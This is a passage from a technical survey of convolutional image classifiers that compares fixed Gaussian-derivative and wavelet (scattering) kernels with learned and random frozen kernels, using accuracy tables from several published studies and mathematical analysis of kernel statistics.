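If the fixed basis is too restrictive, relaxing one restriction should raise accuracy. Perzanowski and Lindeberg tested this by letting training adjust the filter widths, with one $\sigma$ per layer, in a network with a single scale channel. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at its normal size, averaged over five runs, with ordinary sampled Gaussian derivatives.

| Widths | $\sigma$ in the first layer | Accuracy |
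|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 82.9% |
| Fixed | 0.71 | 85.2% |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 86.9% |
| Learned | 1 at the start of training | 87.7% |

Learning the widths gained almost five points over a network that kept $\sigma=1$ in the first layer, but less than one point over the best fixed choice, and on Fashion-MNIST it didn't beat that choice at all. For comparison, changing how pixels beyond the image border were filled in changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points. Most of the benefit thus comes from avoiding a bad scale, and a few well-chosen fixed widths do nearly as well as learned ones. The result also supports the suspicion that $\sigma=1$ was too coarse for Jacobsen's networks, although ImageNet images are much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

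The learned widths grew with depth. In one version of the network, they roughly followed $\tfrac12\times1.7^{k-1}$ in layer $k$, from half a pixel in the first layer to about seven in the sixth. This is close to the constant growth factor that Lindeberg had assumed. In other versions, the width dropped in the last layer, especially when the network rescaled its final outputs.

### Learning the order

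Saldanha and colleagues instead relaxed the limit on derivative order. Each of their kernels is a single product, $\alpha\,G^{\nu_x}(x)\,G^{\nu_y}(y)$, with only three parameters, a learned amplitude $\alpha$ and learned orders $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. Training changes the orders gradually, so they must be able to take values between whole numbers, and the network interpolates between whole-number derivatives to allow this. An order of 1.25, for example, means three quarters of the first derivative plus one quarter of the second. A fractional derivative is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary ones, and it can include orders that a 2-jet excludes.

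The order matters because it sets the number of stripes and hence the frequency. A derivative of order $n$ responds to a wave of frequency $\omega$ in proportion to

$$\omega^n e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

which is largest at $\omega=\sqrt n/\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$, the second derivative prefers a wavelength of 4.4 pixels and the sixth a wavelength of 2.6 pixels.

To test this, Saldanha and colleagues made a dataset of wave patterns in five classes that differed only in frequency. A two-layer network with a fixed basis up to order two and $\sigma=1$ could not recognise the highest frequencies. A network with free 5×5 kernels confused neighbouring frequencies, and the network with learned orders separated the five classes best. A smaller $\sigma$ would also have moved the fixed basis towards higher frequencies, so the experiment doesn't show that high orders are necessary. But higher-order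 derivatives also respond to a narrower band of frequencies relative to the band's centre, which helps to tell similar frequencies apart.

Photographs seem to need higher orders less often. On CIFAR-10, networks whose orders started between 1 and 3 reached 90.6% accuracy, and those starting between 6 and 10 reached 89.5%. Saldanha and colleagues conclude that orders up to three capture most of what these pictures contain, which is consistent with Jacobsen's choice.

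### Off-centre and elongated kernels

All the functions considered so far are round and share one centre. A sum of them can still describe a shifted or stretched shape, but only up to a point. For a Gaussian shifted by a distance $a$, the share of energy that the $N$-jet of the same width explains is

$$E=e^{-m}\sum_{n=0}^{N}\frac{m^n}{n!},\qquad m=\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The 2-jet explains 99% of the energy for a shift of one $\sigma$, 68% for two and 17% for three. Adding orders three and four raises the figures for two and three $\sigma$ to 95% and 53%. The Taylor argument therefore holds near the centre of a kernel and fails towards its edges. A learned position would be useful for kernels like ConvNeXt's off-centre differences, which make up a tenth of the kernels in V2 Tiny.

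Elongated filters are harder to represent with a low-order basis. With the best choice of $\sigma$, the round 2-jet captures only 84% of the energy of an edge detector whose Gaussian is twice as wide along the edge as across it, and only 66% if the ratio is three. Lindeberg considers stretched Gaussians a good model of simple cells in the visual cortex but used round ones for simplicity.

It is less clear how much a network would gain from stretched functions. Learning separate widths along $x$ and $y$ hardly raised accuracy in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, though those kernels could stretch only along the pixel axes. A deep network can also build a long edge from short ones in successive layers, as InceptionV1 does with its lines and curves.

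## Scattering networks: fixed wavelets with learned layers added

A Gaussian-derivative network still learns how to combine its basis functions, whereas a scattering network applies fixed wavelets in every layer and learns only the classifier at the end. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) derived this design mathematically to produce an output that stays the same when an image shifts, changes only slightly when the image deforms slightly, and retains fine detail. Later researchers added learned parts, and the accuracy gained from each addition indicates what fixed wavelets lack.

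### Convolving, taking the modulus and averaging

Let $\psi_\lambda$ be a complex wavelet whose scale and orientation are given by $\lambda$. The network convolves the image $x$ with it and takes the modulus (the absolute value) of the result. It can then repeat both steps with a second wavelet. Finally it averages each map over a Gaussian window $\phi_J$ about $2^J$ pixels wide:

$$S_0=x*\phi_J,\qquad S_1(\lambda_1)=|x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\phi_J,\qquad S_2(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\big||x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|*\phi_J$$

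These are the scattering coefficients of order zero, one and two. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) used a Morlet wavelet with $\sigma=0.85$ and a frequency of $3\pi/4$ radians per pixel at the finest scale, which is a wavelength of 2.7 pixels. Each coarser wavelet is a copy of the previous one at twice the size. With these values, the mean subtracted to form the Morlet wavelet is 13% of the window's mean.

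The modulus is needed because a wavelet has zero mean, so without it the average of $x*\psi_\lambda$ over the whole image would be zero for every image, even after further linear filtering. Bruna and Mallat require the nonlinear function to commute with deformations, preserve energy and never increase the distance between two signals. Under a mild technical condition, only the modulus meets all three requirements, up to a constant phase factor.

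Averaging the modulus discards how it varies across the image, and the second wavelet recovers part of this information. Suppose an image contains two waves with the same orientation and wavelengths of four and five pixels, both within the band of one wavelet. The waves go in and out of phase, so the modulus rises and falls at the difference of their frequencies, $\tfrac14-\tfrac15=\tfrac1{20}$, or once every 20 pixels. A coarser wavelet can detect this slow variation.

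Because the modulus moves energy to lower frequencies, second wavelets that are as fine as the first or finer pick up very little, and the network leaves them out. With three scales and eight orientations, there is one coefficient of order zero and $3\times8=24$ of order one. For order two there are three ways to choose a finer and a coarser scale and $8\times8$ pairs of orientations, which makes 192. The total is

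$$1+24+192=217$$

per colour channel at each position. The window is eight pixels wide, so it is enough to keep one position in eight along each axis. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels becomes 651 maps of 28×28 numbers, about 3.4 times as many numbers as the original, and none of the filters that produce them is learned.

Most of the energy is in the low orders. For photographs of objects and a window of eight pixels, Bruna and Mallat found 76% in order zero, 22% in order one, 1.5% in order two and 0.02% in order three. With a window as large as the image, order two holds 22%. As with kernels, energy is a poor guide to importance. On handwritten digits, again with an eight-pixel window, adding order two removed about 30% of the classification errors, while adding order three helped only marginally.

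### Shifts and small deformations

A simpler way to ignore shifts is to take the moduli of the image's Fourier coefficients, since a shift changes only their phases. But Mallat shows that these moduli are unstable when an image deforms. For example, stretching a pattern of 100 stripes across the image by 1% leaves 99 stripes in the same width. The energy moves to a different Fourier coefficient, so the two sets of moduli have almost nothing in common although the pictures look alike.

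A wavelet responds to a band of frequencies whose width grows in proportion to the frequency at its centre. For Bruna and Mallat's Morlet wavelet, a 1% stretch changes the strength of the response to a wave by less than 2% of the maximum. Mallat turned this into a general guarantee. Let a deformation move the point $u$ by $\tau(u)$, and call the deformed image $x_\tau$. If the deformation is smooth, the scattering coefficients up to order $m$ satisfy

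$$\|S(x_\tau)-S(x)\|\le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\max_u|\tau(u)|+\max_u|\nabla\tau(u)|\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The first term in the brackets measures how far points move relative to the window, and the second measures local stretching. For a pure shift, the second term is zero. Enlarging an image by 2% moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by two pixels. With a window of eight pixels, the terms are then 0.25 and 0.02, so the movement dominates. With a window of 128 pixels, they are about equal. A larger window therefore gives more invariance, but it also loses more information about where things are.

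A network that outputs zero for every image would satisfy this guarantee, so Mallat also proved that, for suitable wavelets, the coefficients of all orders together have exactly the energy of the image. Bruna and Mallat's Morlet wavelets meet the condition for this result only approximately, and a single transform with them may lose up to a quarter of the energy.

The theory explains why a network might need filters at several scales, a nonlinear step and more than one layer, but it does not predict that training an ordinary network will produce wavelets. Training only rewards correct classification, and a network might become tolerant of shifts and deformations in other ways.

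### Removing the phase

At each position, the wavelet's response is a complex number $A\,e^{i\theta}$. The amplitude $A$ measures how strongly the image matches the wavelet's stripes, and the phase $\theta$ gives the position of the image's stripes within a cycle. The modulus keeps only $A$, so it serves the same function as the complex Gabor units in InceptionV1.

A single real filter, such as a first Gaussian derivative, cannot separate amplitude from phase in this way. The absolute value of its response to a grating falls to zero twice per cycle, so most of the variation is at twice the original frequency instead of a lower one. Bruna and Mallat note that averaged absolute responses of Gaussian derivatives approximate SIFT, a widely used hand-designed image descriptor. They consider these derivatives well suited to edges, but not selective enough in frequency and direction to distinguish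 complex patterns. These limits are a reason to prefer Morlet wavelets, one that the shape of a kernel with a single edge could not provide.

Wavelets of neighbouring scales and orientations overlap, so for suitable wavelets one can reconstruct the image without the phase, from the unaveraged moduli and a blurred copy of the image. Averaging the moduli causes most of the information loss, which is why the network needs higher orders.

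The method of removing the phase also affects stability. Mallat considers multiplying each wavelet's whole response by a wave that cancels its oscillation and by a single phase factor taken from the image's Fourier transform. The average is then nonzero and does not change when the image shifts, but it is proportional to the modulus of one Fourier coefficient, so it is again unstable under stretching. Taking the modulus of the wavelet response avoids this instability because it acts separately at every position.

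### Digits and textures without learned filters

Bruna and Mallat tested scattering with two classifiers on MNIST. One describes each digit by its average scattering coefficients and their main directions of variation, found by PCA, and assigns an image to the digit whose description fits best. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a more flexible method. The table compares their test error rates with that of a convolutional network that learned all its filters.

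| Training images | Scattering, PCA | Scattering, SVM | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 60,000 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The advantage is largest when training images are scarce, as with GaborNet and the Gaussian-derivative networks. Scattering suits digits particularly well because much of the variation between images of the same digit consists of small shifts and deformations, which the transform was designed to tolerate.

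Scattering networks also work well on textures. The exact position of a thread in cloth does not help identify the material, so the network can average its coefficients over the entire image. On the CUReT collection, which shows 61 materials under varying light and viewing angles, the error was 0.5% with coefficients up to order one and 0.2% with order two. Earlier methods had reached 1.5% and 2.4%. However, Bruna and Mallat got 1% from an averaged Fourier spectrum with the same simple classifier, so part of the improvement over earlier work did not require wavelets.

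Second-order coefficients can distinguish textures that have the same power spectrum. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with Gaussian noise that had the same power spectrum. They measured the squared distance from the photograph's coefficients to the average for the noise and divided it by the variance of the noise coefficients. The result was 1 for first-order coefficients, so the photograph was no further from the average than another sample of noise would be. It was 5 for second-order coefficients. They detect the kind of non-Gaussian structure that independent component analysis uses to find Gabor-like filters in photographs.

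Bruna and Mallat expected scattering to work less well on photographs of objects, because chairs, for example, differ in ways that shifts, rotations and slight deformations can't account for. They concluded that a network must learn to handle such variation from data. They proposed keeping scattering for the first two layers and learning the filters of the layers above.

### Learned mixing between fixed wavelets

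In 2017, Oyallon and colleagues built hybrid networks by putting ordinary learned layers on top of a scattering transform. In 2020, Zarka and colleagues added a learned sparse dictionary, which represents the scattering coefficients with a few of its functions. In 2021, Zarka, Guth and Mallat put learned channel mixing between the wavelet layers.

Mixing might matter because every coefficient in the order-two formula is computed from the map produced by a single first wavelet $\psi_{\lambda_1}$, so the network never compares two orientations at the same place. Suppose one image contains separate patches of horizontal and vertical stripes, and a second image has the same patches superimposed to form a plaid. If the wavelets separate the orientations well, each map in the second image is a shifted copy of the corresponding map in the first. All coefficients are then the same when averaged over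 the whole image, so no classifier that uses only these averages can tell the two images apart.

Adding the horizontal and vertical maps before applying the next wavelet distinguishes the plaid from the separate patches without changing the wavelets, because the sum has one strong peak for the plaid and two weaker peaks for the patches. InceptionV1's corner and boundary detectors depend on such combinations.

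Each block of Zarka, Guth and Mallat's network has the form

$$z=P\,N\,\rho(Wx),\qquad y=F^{\top}\rho_t(Fz)$$

The fixed wavelets $W$ do all the spatial filtering. After a nonlinear step $\rho$, the network normalises each channel ($N$), and a learned pointwise layer $P$ mixes the channels and reduces their number. A second learned pointwise layer $F$ increases the number of channels, $\rho_t$ sets small values to zero, and the transpose of $F$ brings the number back down. Training such a network is therefore frozen-kernel training with wavelets as the kernels. Most of what the network learns is how to mix channels, as in ConvNeXt, where the pointwise layers hold about nine tenths of the weights.

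### A texture classifier that starts as a scattering transform

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues compared this design with networks whose wavelets can change in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026). They wanted to understand the particular weights a network learns. Many architectures imitate a known algorithm whatever their weights are, so the imitation doesn't explain the weights that training finds. Zhang and colleagues instead started with weights that carry out a known algorithm exactly, and discouraged large changes to them during training.

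The algorithm is the scattering transform. It runs through four to six blocks, each with 5×5 filters in four orientations. Every block halves the resolution, so the same small filters act at a coarser scale in the next one. If $g_k$ is the wavelet with orientation $k$, the kernel from input channel $c'$ to the output for channel $c$ and orientation $k$ starts as

$$w_{(c,k),c'}=\begin{cases}g_k & \text{if } c'=c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

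Training can reshape the wavelets and make the zero kernels nonzero for a limited number of neighbouring channels, so that channels mix. Zhang and colleagues first train only the final classifier and then the whole network, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance between the filters' current and starting weights.

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. If the weights stay within a distance $R$ of their initial values and there are $M$ training images, the main term of the bound grows with $R/\sqrt M$, provided that small changes to the weights change the output only slightly. They use the bound as a design principle and do not calculate its value for the trained networks.

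Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four image collections. SuroTex contains textures from everyday surroundings and is closest to classical texture images. DTD contains 47 categories of textures, EuroSAT contains satellite images of land use, and MinC-2500 shows materials in ordinary scenes. The table gives accuracy on test images. The random-start network has the same architecture as the one that starts from scattering. The last column gives results for Zarka, Guth and Mallat's design, with layer sizes that Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each collection.

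| Collection | Share of training images used | Fixed scattering | Random start | Scattering start, no penalty | Scattering start, $\lambda=1$ | Fixed wavelets, learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuroTex | 2% | 34.7% | 49.0% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| SuroTex | 100% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| DTD | 10% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 6.9% |
| DTD | 100% | 35.4% | 34.1% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
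| EuroSAT | 0.5% | 27.8% | 45.4% | 64.8% | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| EuroSAT | 100% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MinC-2500 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 11.9% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| MinC-2500 | 100% | 40.6% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 69.6% |

Starting from wavelets helps most when there are few training images. On EuroSAT, it raises accuracy over a random start by 19 points with eight or nine images per category, but by only 2.5 points with the full training set. On SuroTex, the advantage shrinks from 11 points with one image per category to almost nothing. DTD is the exception, with an advantage of 8 to 11 points throughout, though even its full training set has only about 3,000 images.

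On MinC-2500, the largest gain comes from channel mixing. Replacing fixed scattering with fixed wavelets and learned mixing raises accuracy by 29 points without learning any spatial filters. Allowing the wavelets to change, with mixing only among a few neighbouring channels, gains 17 points. The comparison is imperfect because the mixing network has 9.5 million weights and eight orientations, while the other has 2.6 million and four. It also doesn't show that wavelets are better than learned filters, since a network with both learned filters and extensive mixing might do better.

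On DTD, the mixing network is far less accurate than fixed scattering. It has 26.8 million weights and classifies almost all of its training images correctly, but only 22% of the test images. Learning the mixing therefore requires a fairly large training set, whereas the wavelets are useful without being learned.

The penalty always lowers accuracy when all training images are available. With $\lambda=1$, which keeps the filters close to the wavelets, the drop ranges from 1.2 points on SuroTex to 7.2 on MinC-2500, so the changes that training makes to the starting weights are useful. With the smallest training sets, the drop is at most two points. In most cases, the penalty also narrows the gap between training and test performance, from 20 points to three on MinC-2500.

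Textures are a favourable case for this approach. Zhang and colleagues treat a texture as a sample from a random process with the same statistics everywhere, so averages over one image, such as scattering coefficients, estimate the statistics of the process. They left out CUReT and another classical collection because fixed scattering already does so well on them that fine-tuning could hardly improve it. An object such as a face depends on the arrangement of its parts, and averaging over the whole image loses that arrangement. The drop from 94.6% on SuroTex to 40.6% on MinC-2500 fits this explanation, though the collections also differ in their categories and overall difficulty.

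### Whether the trained filters are still wavelets

Every wavelet has zero mean, so Zhang and colleagues first measured how far the weights of each trained filter are from summing to zero. Large sums were normal in the randomly initialised network, where the median filter was about as far off as the worst one. In the networks that started from scattering, the median filter's sum stayed much smaller, and a stronger penalty reduced it further. The worst filter moved further from zero mean with more training images, but the penalty limited this.

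Zhang and colleagues call the test weak because zero mean is necessary for a wavelet but not sufficient. For example, subtracting the mean from a 5×5 kernel of random numbers removes only 1/25 of its energy on average. The kernel then passes the test perfectly but looks as random as before.

A filter that fails the test is not a wavelet, but it could still belong to another fixed basis. A plain Gaussian also fails, and blurs were by far the most common type of kernel in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, so a basis that includes the Gaussian might still describe the filters of the randomly initialised network well. The failure may also partly reflect the filters' initial values, since random starting weights rarely sum to zero and nothing in ordinary training pushes them towards it.

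A more specific test compares each trained filter $w$ with the closest Morlet wavelet $m$, found by adjusting orientation, frequency, width and elongation:

$$\rho=\frac{\|w-m\|}{\|w\|}$$

The square of $\rho$ is the share of the filter's energy that the wavelet leaves unexplained, so $\rho=0.3$ corresponds to 9%. Filters that had moved less during training were closer to the Morlet family on all four collections. Among networks that had moved equally far, those that started from scattering stayed much closer to the family than those that started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smaller movement alone does not explain why the filters resemble wavelets.

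That comparison favours the scattering start, however. The starting filter $w_0$ is itself a Morlet wavelet, so the closest one can't be further away than $w_0$, and

$$\rho\le\frac{\|w-w_0\|}{\|w\|}$$

A small movement therefore guarantees a small $\rho$, whereas a random filter that moves equally far would not be expected to end up near a wavelet. A better control would add random changes of the same size to the original wavelets. A complex 5×5 filter has 50 real numbers, and the Morlet fit adjusts four parameters. For small random changes, the fit could account for about 4/50 of the squared distance, which leaves $\rho$ at about 96% of its upper limit. If $\rho$ is well below that for the trained filters, training has mostly turned one Morlet wavelet into another.

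Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the filters still cover the different orientations and frequencies, as a scattering transform requires. With $\lambda=1$, the fitted orientations, frequencies and widths hardly changed, but without the penalty they changed substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT. Gauthier and colleagues had taken a stricter approach in 2022. They trained only the parameters of the Morlet wavelets, much as GaborNet does with Gabor functions, so their filters remain wavelets.

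A trained network could keep all its wavelets and still not be a scattering transform. The original scattering algorithm processes each channel separately, but training can change the kernels between channels from zero to nonzero values. The network can then compute something new by combining the wavelets' outputs. On MinC-2500, fixed scattering had the most to gain from such combinations.

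## Standard 3×3 kernels and networks with random frozen kernels

Frozen kernels work well when they are the eight ConvNeXt shapes, Gaussian-derivative models of those shapes, or wavelets. Perhaps all of these functions are close to what an image classifier needs. Or perhaps almost any spatial kernels would do, as long as the network can learn to mix its channels. Evidence on this question comes from what ordinary trained kernels have in common and from how well networks perform with random frozen kernels.

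### Statistics of 1.46 billion trained kernels

Most kernels in use are 3×3, and a multiscale basis of Gaussian derivatives can fit any kernel of that size. A good fit to one such kernel is therefore uninformative, but a large collection can still show regularities. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) gathered 1,464,797,156 kernels of this size from 21,436 layers of 647 trained networks. The networks cover 11 tasks and 71 training datasets, though 355 are ImageNet classifiers.

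To study shape alone, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, then computed the collection's nine principal components. The components were often similar across groups of networks, but their shares of the variance differed, and sometimes their order did too.

Every kernel is the average kernel plus a weighted sum of the nine patterns, so one can compare two groups by the distributions of their coefficients. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions for component $i$, and $\hat a_i$ is that component's share of the variance, the shift between the groups is

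$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i)\right]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The measure treats components one at a time, so it misses differences in how kernels combine them.

Networks trained for classification, segmentation and object detection had similar kernel distributions, partly because segmentation and detection networks often contain a classifier. The main exception was networks trained to tell generated images from real ones, whose kernels were distributed almost like random starting weights. The subject of the training images made little difference. Depth mattered more, as the last tenth of the layers stood out most and classifiers differed from each other most in their first and last layers. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that any sufficiently large and varied dataset will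 do for pretraining, which agrees with the narrower version of the master key hypothesis.

On average, 12% of the kernels in a layer in the collection had only weights close to zero, so they had little or no effect. In 9.9% of the layers, more than half of the kernels were like this. Networks too large for their task had the most of these kernels, while networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had hardly any in their deeper layers. Because the shape analysis scales every kernel to the same maximum, it counts a kernel with almost no effect as much as a strong one.

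Gavrikov and Keuper also measured variety within a layer by the entropy of the variance shares, $H=-\sum_i\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i$. It is zero if all kernels are multiples of one pattern, and $\log_{10}9\approx0.95$ if the variance is spread evenly, as in a large layer of random kernels. The entropy averaged 0.69 and fell with depth from 0.75 to 0.5. Three equally strong components would give an entropy of about 0.5, so the kernels of deep layers vary in only a few ways.

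### Patterns shared within filters and between networks

Haase and Amthor (2020), in *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions*, noticed that many of the kernels within one filter of a standard layer are copies of one pattern, scaled by positive or negative factors. In one ResNet-50 filter, they could see the pattern in 52 of the 128 kernels. When they ran PCA on each filter's kernels separately, the first component explained about 50% of the variance on average in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50.

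For 128 kernels of independent random numbers, the first component would explain about 17% of the variance. A stricter baseline would use kernels from different filters of the same layer, because smooth kernels resemble each other even without a common pattern.

If the copies were exact, the kernel from channel $i$ to output $j$ would be $w_{ji}=a_{ji}\,b_j$, with one pattern $b_j$ per filter. The usual depthwise and pointwise pair, $w_{ji}=p_{ji}\,w_i$, instead has one pattern per input channel. Haase and Amthor therefore reversed the order, mixing the channels first and then applying the depthwise kernel. In ResNets, their layers scored up to 9.5 points higher on ImageNet than the standard ones. This saving needs no fixed basis, as with the rotated copies in InceptionV1.

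In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) looked for patterns that different networks share. They trained versions of VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolutional layers, using 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 kernels, and computed the principal components of each layer's kernels. From the second layer on, the components were much the same at every depth and for every kernel size, though slightly wider in deeper layers. They also appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and slightly distorted versions appeared in a network trained on ImageNet photographs with random labels.

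The channel mixing varied more between networks. Before comparing two networks, Guth and Ménard rotated the channels of one to match the other as closely as possible, because the order of channels is arbitrary. Networks trained on different image collections then had similar mixing weights over several layers, though the similarity faded towards the classifier. But a network trained on random labels mixed its channels quite differently from one trained on true labels. The spatial patterns therefore seem to carry little information about the task.

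### Derivatives from smooth noise

On a 3×3 grid, symmetry largely determines the principal components of a collection of kernels. If the collection has the same statistics after a left–right or an up–down reflection, each component can be chosen so that each reflection either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign. The only pattern that changes sign under both reflections has alternating signs in the four corners and zeros elsewhere. This pattern is the discrete mixed derivative $\partial_{xy}$, and it is a principal component of any such collection, whatever its kernels detect.

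Smoothness determines the order. Take a row of three random weights with equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the ends. Its components are

$$(1,\;1.19,\;1),\qquad(-1,\;0,\;1),\qquad(1,\;-1.69,\;1)$$

with 61%, 25% and 14% of the variance. These are a blur, a first difference and something close to a second difference. If the correlations in a 3×3 kernel are products of such correlations along the rows and columns, its components are products of these vectors.

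| Component | Derivative order | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0 | 38% |
| Horizontal and vertical first derivatives | 1 | 15% each |
| Second derivatives along $x$ and $y$ | 2 | 8% each |
| Mixed derivative | 2 | 6% |
| The other three | 3 and 4 | 9% together |

The first six components form a discrete 2-jet and account for 91% of the variance, compared with 67% for independent weights, even though the kernels are smooth noise and none was designed to detect edges or bars. The kernels' entropy is 0.80, so some of the low entropy in trained layers may also come from smoothness.

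Larger kernels behave similarly, because the leading components of smooth noise are slowly varying waves. We would therefore expect the agreement that Guth and Ménard found across kernel sizes, datasets and labels if all these networks simply learn smooth kernels.

Gavrikov and Keuper found roughly Gaussian distributions of coefficients in layers without many degenerate kernels, and attribute most of the irregular distributions to degeneration. If a layer contained separate types of detector, many of its kernels would have one large coefficient and several small ones. Kernels in a 3×3 layer with little degeneration thus look more like varied smooth noise than like a set of edges, bars and blobs.

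### Training only the channel mixing

Guth and Ménard also trained a network with their shared patterns frozen. It filters each channel with the five leading patterns and their negatives, then rectifies the results, and training sets only the pointwise layers. They report that this network recovers most of the original accuracy, but random patterns might have done as well.

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey tested random kernels in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025, in circulation since 2022). They rebuilt ResNets so that each input channel has its own nine 3×3 kernels, followed by a pointwise layer that mixes the channels. With the kernels frozen at their random starting values, accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was only slightly below that of fully trained versions, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Accuracy was far lower when they froze the channel mixing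 and trained the kernels.

Some frozen kernels worked poorly. Accuracy dropped considerably when all channels shared the same nine random kernels, dropped further with a plain average over the 3×3 window, and collapsed when every kernel only copied its input. More than three quarters of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's kernels mostly copy their input, but a network evidently needs the others too.

The drop with nine shared kernels is puzzling because nine random 3×3 kernels are almost always linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can produce any 3×3 kernel. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap in the frequencies that random kernels respond to. Producing some kernels would then require large weights that nearly cancel, which may be hard to learn. Because all channels share the same nine kernels, the same target kernels would be hard to produce in every channel.

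Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the random spatial kernels of well-known networks and trained everything else. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.3. Its blocks contain only 3×3 layers, whereas the others place a pointwise layer after the spatial one. If there is no nonlinearity between these two layers, the pointwise layer can combine the frozen filters into new ones.

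To isolate this effect, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer with a layer of $E$ times as many random filters, followed directly by a pointwise layer that restores the original number of channels. The table gives single-run ImageNet accuracies for a variant of ResNet-18.

| Pointwise layer added | Spatial filters frozen | Spatial filters learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 72.6% |
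| $E=1$ | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| $E=8$ | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| $E=64$ | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| $E=128$ | 72.3% | – |

With $E=64$, the frozen network is as good as the original. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with $E=128$ reached 91.9% accuracy against the original's 91.6%, averaged over four runs. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the random filters prevent overfitting. With $E=1$, the frozen network also matched the accuracy of learned filters when it was wide enough (about 128 channels in the first stage instead of 16) or deep enough (about 260 layers instead of 20).

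### When random filters stop being a restriction

These results may be weaker evidence than they appear against any claim that a particular basis is necessary. A filter with $C$ input channels has $k^2C$ weights, so $k^2C$ linearly independent random filters can be combined to build every possible filter exactly. With equally many input and output channels, the layer has $EC$ random filters and reaches this number at $E=k^2$, which is 9 for 3×3 kernels, 25 for 5×5, 49 for 7×7 and 81 for 9×9.

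At $E=64$, the frozen 3×3 network can therefore represent everything the ordinary one can. Its random kernels are only an unusual coordinate system for learned filters, so the result shows that training works well in these coordinates, not that image classification works with random kernels.

The row for $E=1$ is better evidence for the objection. The combined filters lie in a random subspace with a ninth of the dimensions of the full space, which contains on average 11% of the energy of any given filter. The network still reaches 61.3%, about ten points less than with learned filters. Much of its accuracy apparently doesn't depend on having particular spatial filters, although the ten-point difference does.

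Real networks usually have normalisation and rectification between the spatial and the pointwise layer, so the pointwise layer combines rectified feature maps instead of filters. When Gavrikov and Keuper added both steps to their small ResNet at $E=64$, frozen filters reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and learned ones 94.7%. Without these steps, frozen filters had been half a percentage point more accurate. The shape of each kernel thus matters more when a nonlinear step follows it.

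### Large kernels and where their weights lie

Gavrikov and Keuper also tried 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 kernels. The gap between frozen and learned filters grew with kernel size, partly because larger kernels have more weights, but a large enough $E$ closed it for every size. They found that large learned kernels vary mostly at their centres while their outer weights stay nearly constant, whereas combinations of random filters vary equally everywhere.

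A depthwise layer makes the problem harder because each channel has only one kernel. Trockman and colleagues tested such networks with frozen random kernels whose weights were independent, and with ones drawn from their Gaussian formula, which correlates neighbouring weights and concentrates the variance at the centre. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after 50 epochs, using the better of two settings of the formula. The numbers beside ConvMixer are its channel and layer counts.

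| Network | Kernel size | Frozen, independent | Frozen, formula | Learned, independent start | Learned, formula start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer 512/12 | 9×9 | 60.5% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| ConvMixer 1024/12 | 9×9 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| ConvMixer 1024/32 | 9×9 | 64.9% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| ConvNeXt Atto | 7×7 | 51.4% | 64.5% | 70.0% | 68.1% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 7×7 | 64.2% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 77.1% |

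Independent random kernels lowered ConvNeXt Tiny's accuracy by almost 12 points. In the 12-layer ConvMixer, doubling the width reduced the drop from 6.6 to 4.6 points, so more channels help but don't make up for unsuitable kernels. The eight Gaussian models that Lindeberg and colleagues froze in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point, but that network also had longer training and pretrained starting weights.

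Random kernels drawn from the formula recover 11 of the 12 points in ConvNeXt Tiny, although they don't come from a fixed set of edges, bars or blobs. The formula's parameter acts as the variance of a Gaussian, corresponding here to a width of 0.39 pixels in the first block and 0.95 in the last. The kernels therefore concentrate on a few central pixels, much like the narrow blurs and differences that ConvNeXt learns.

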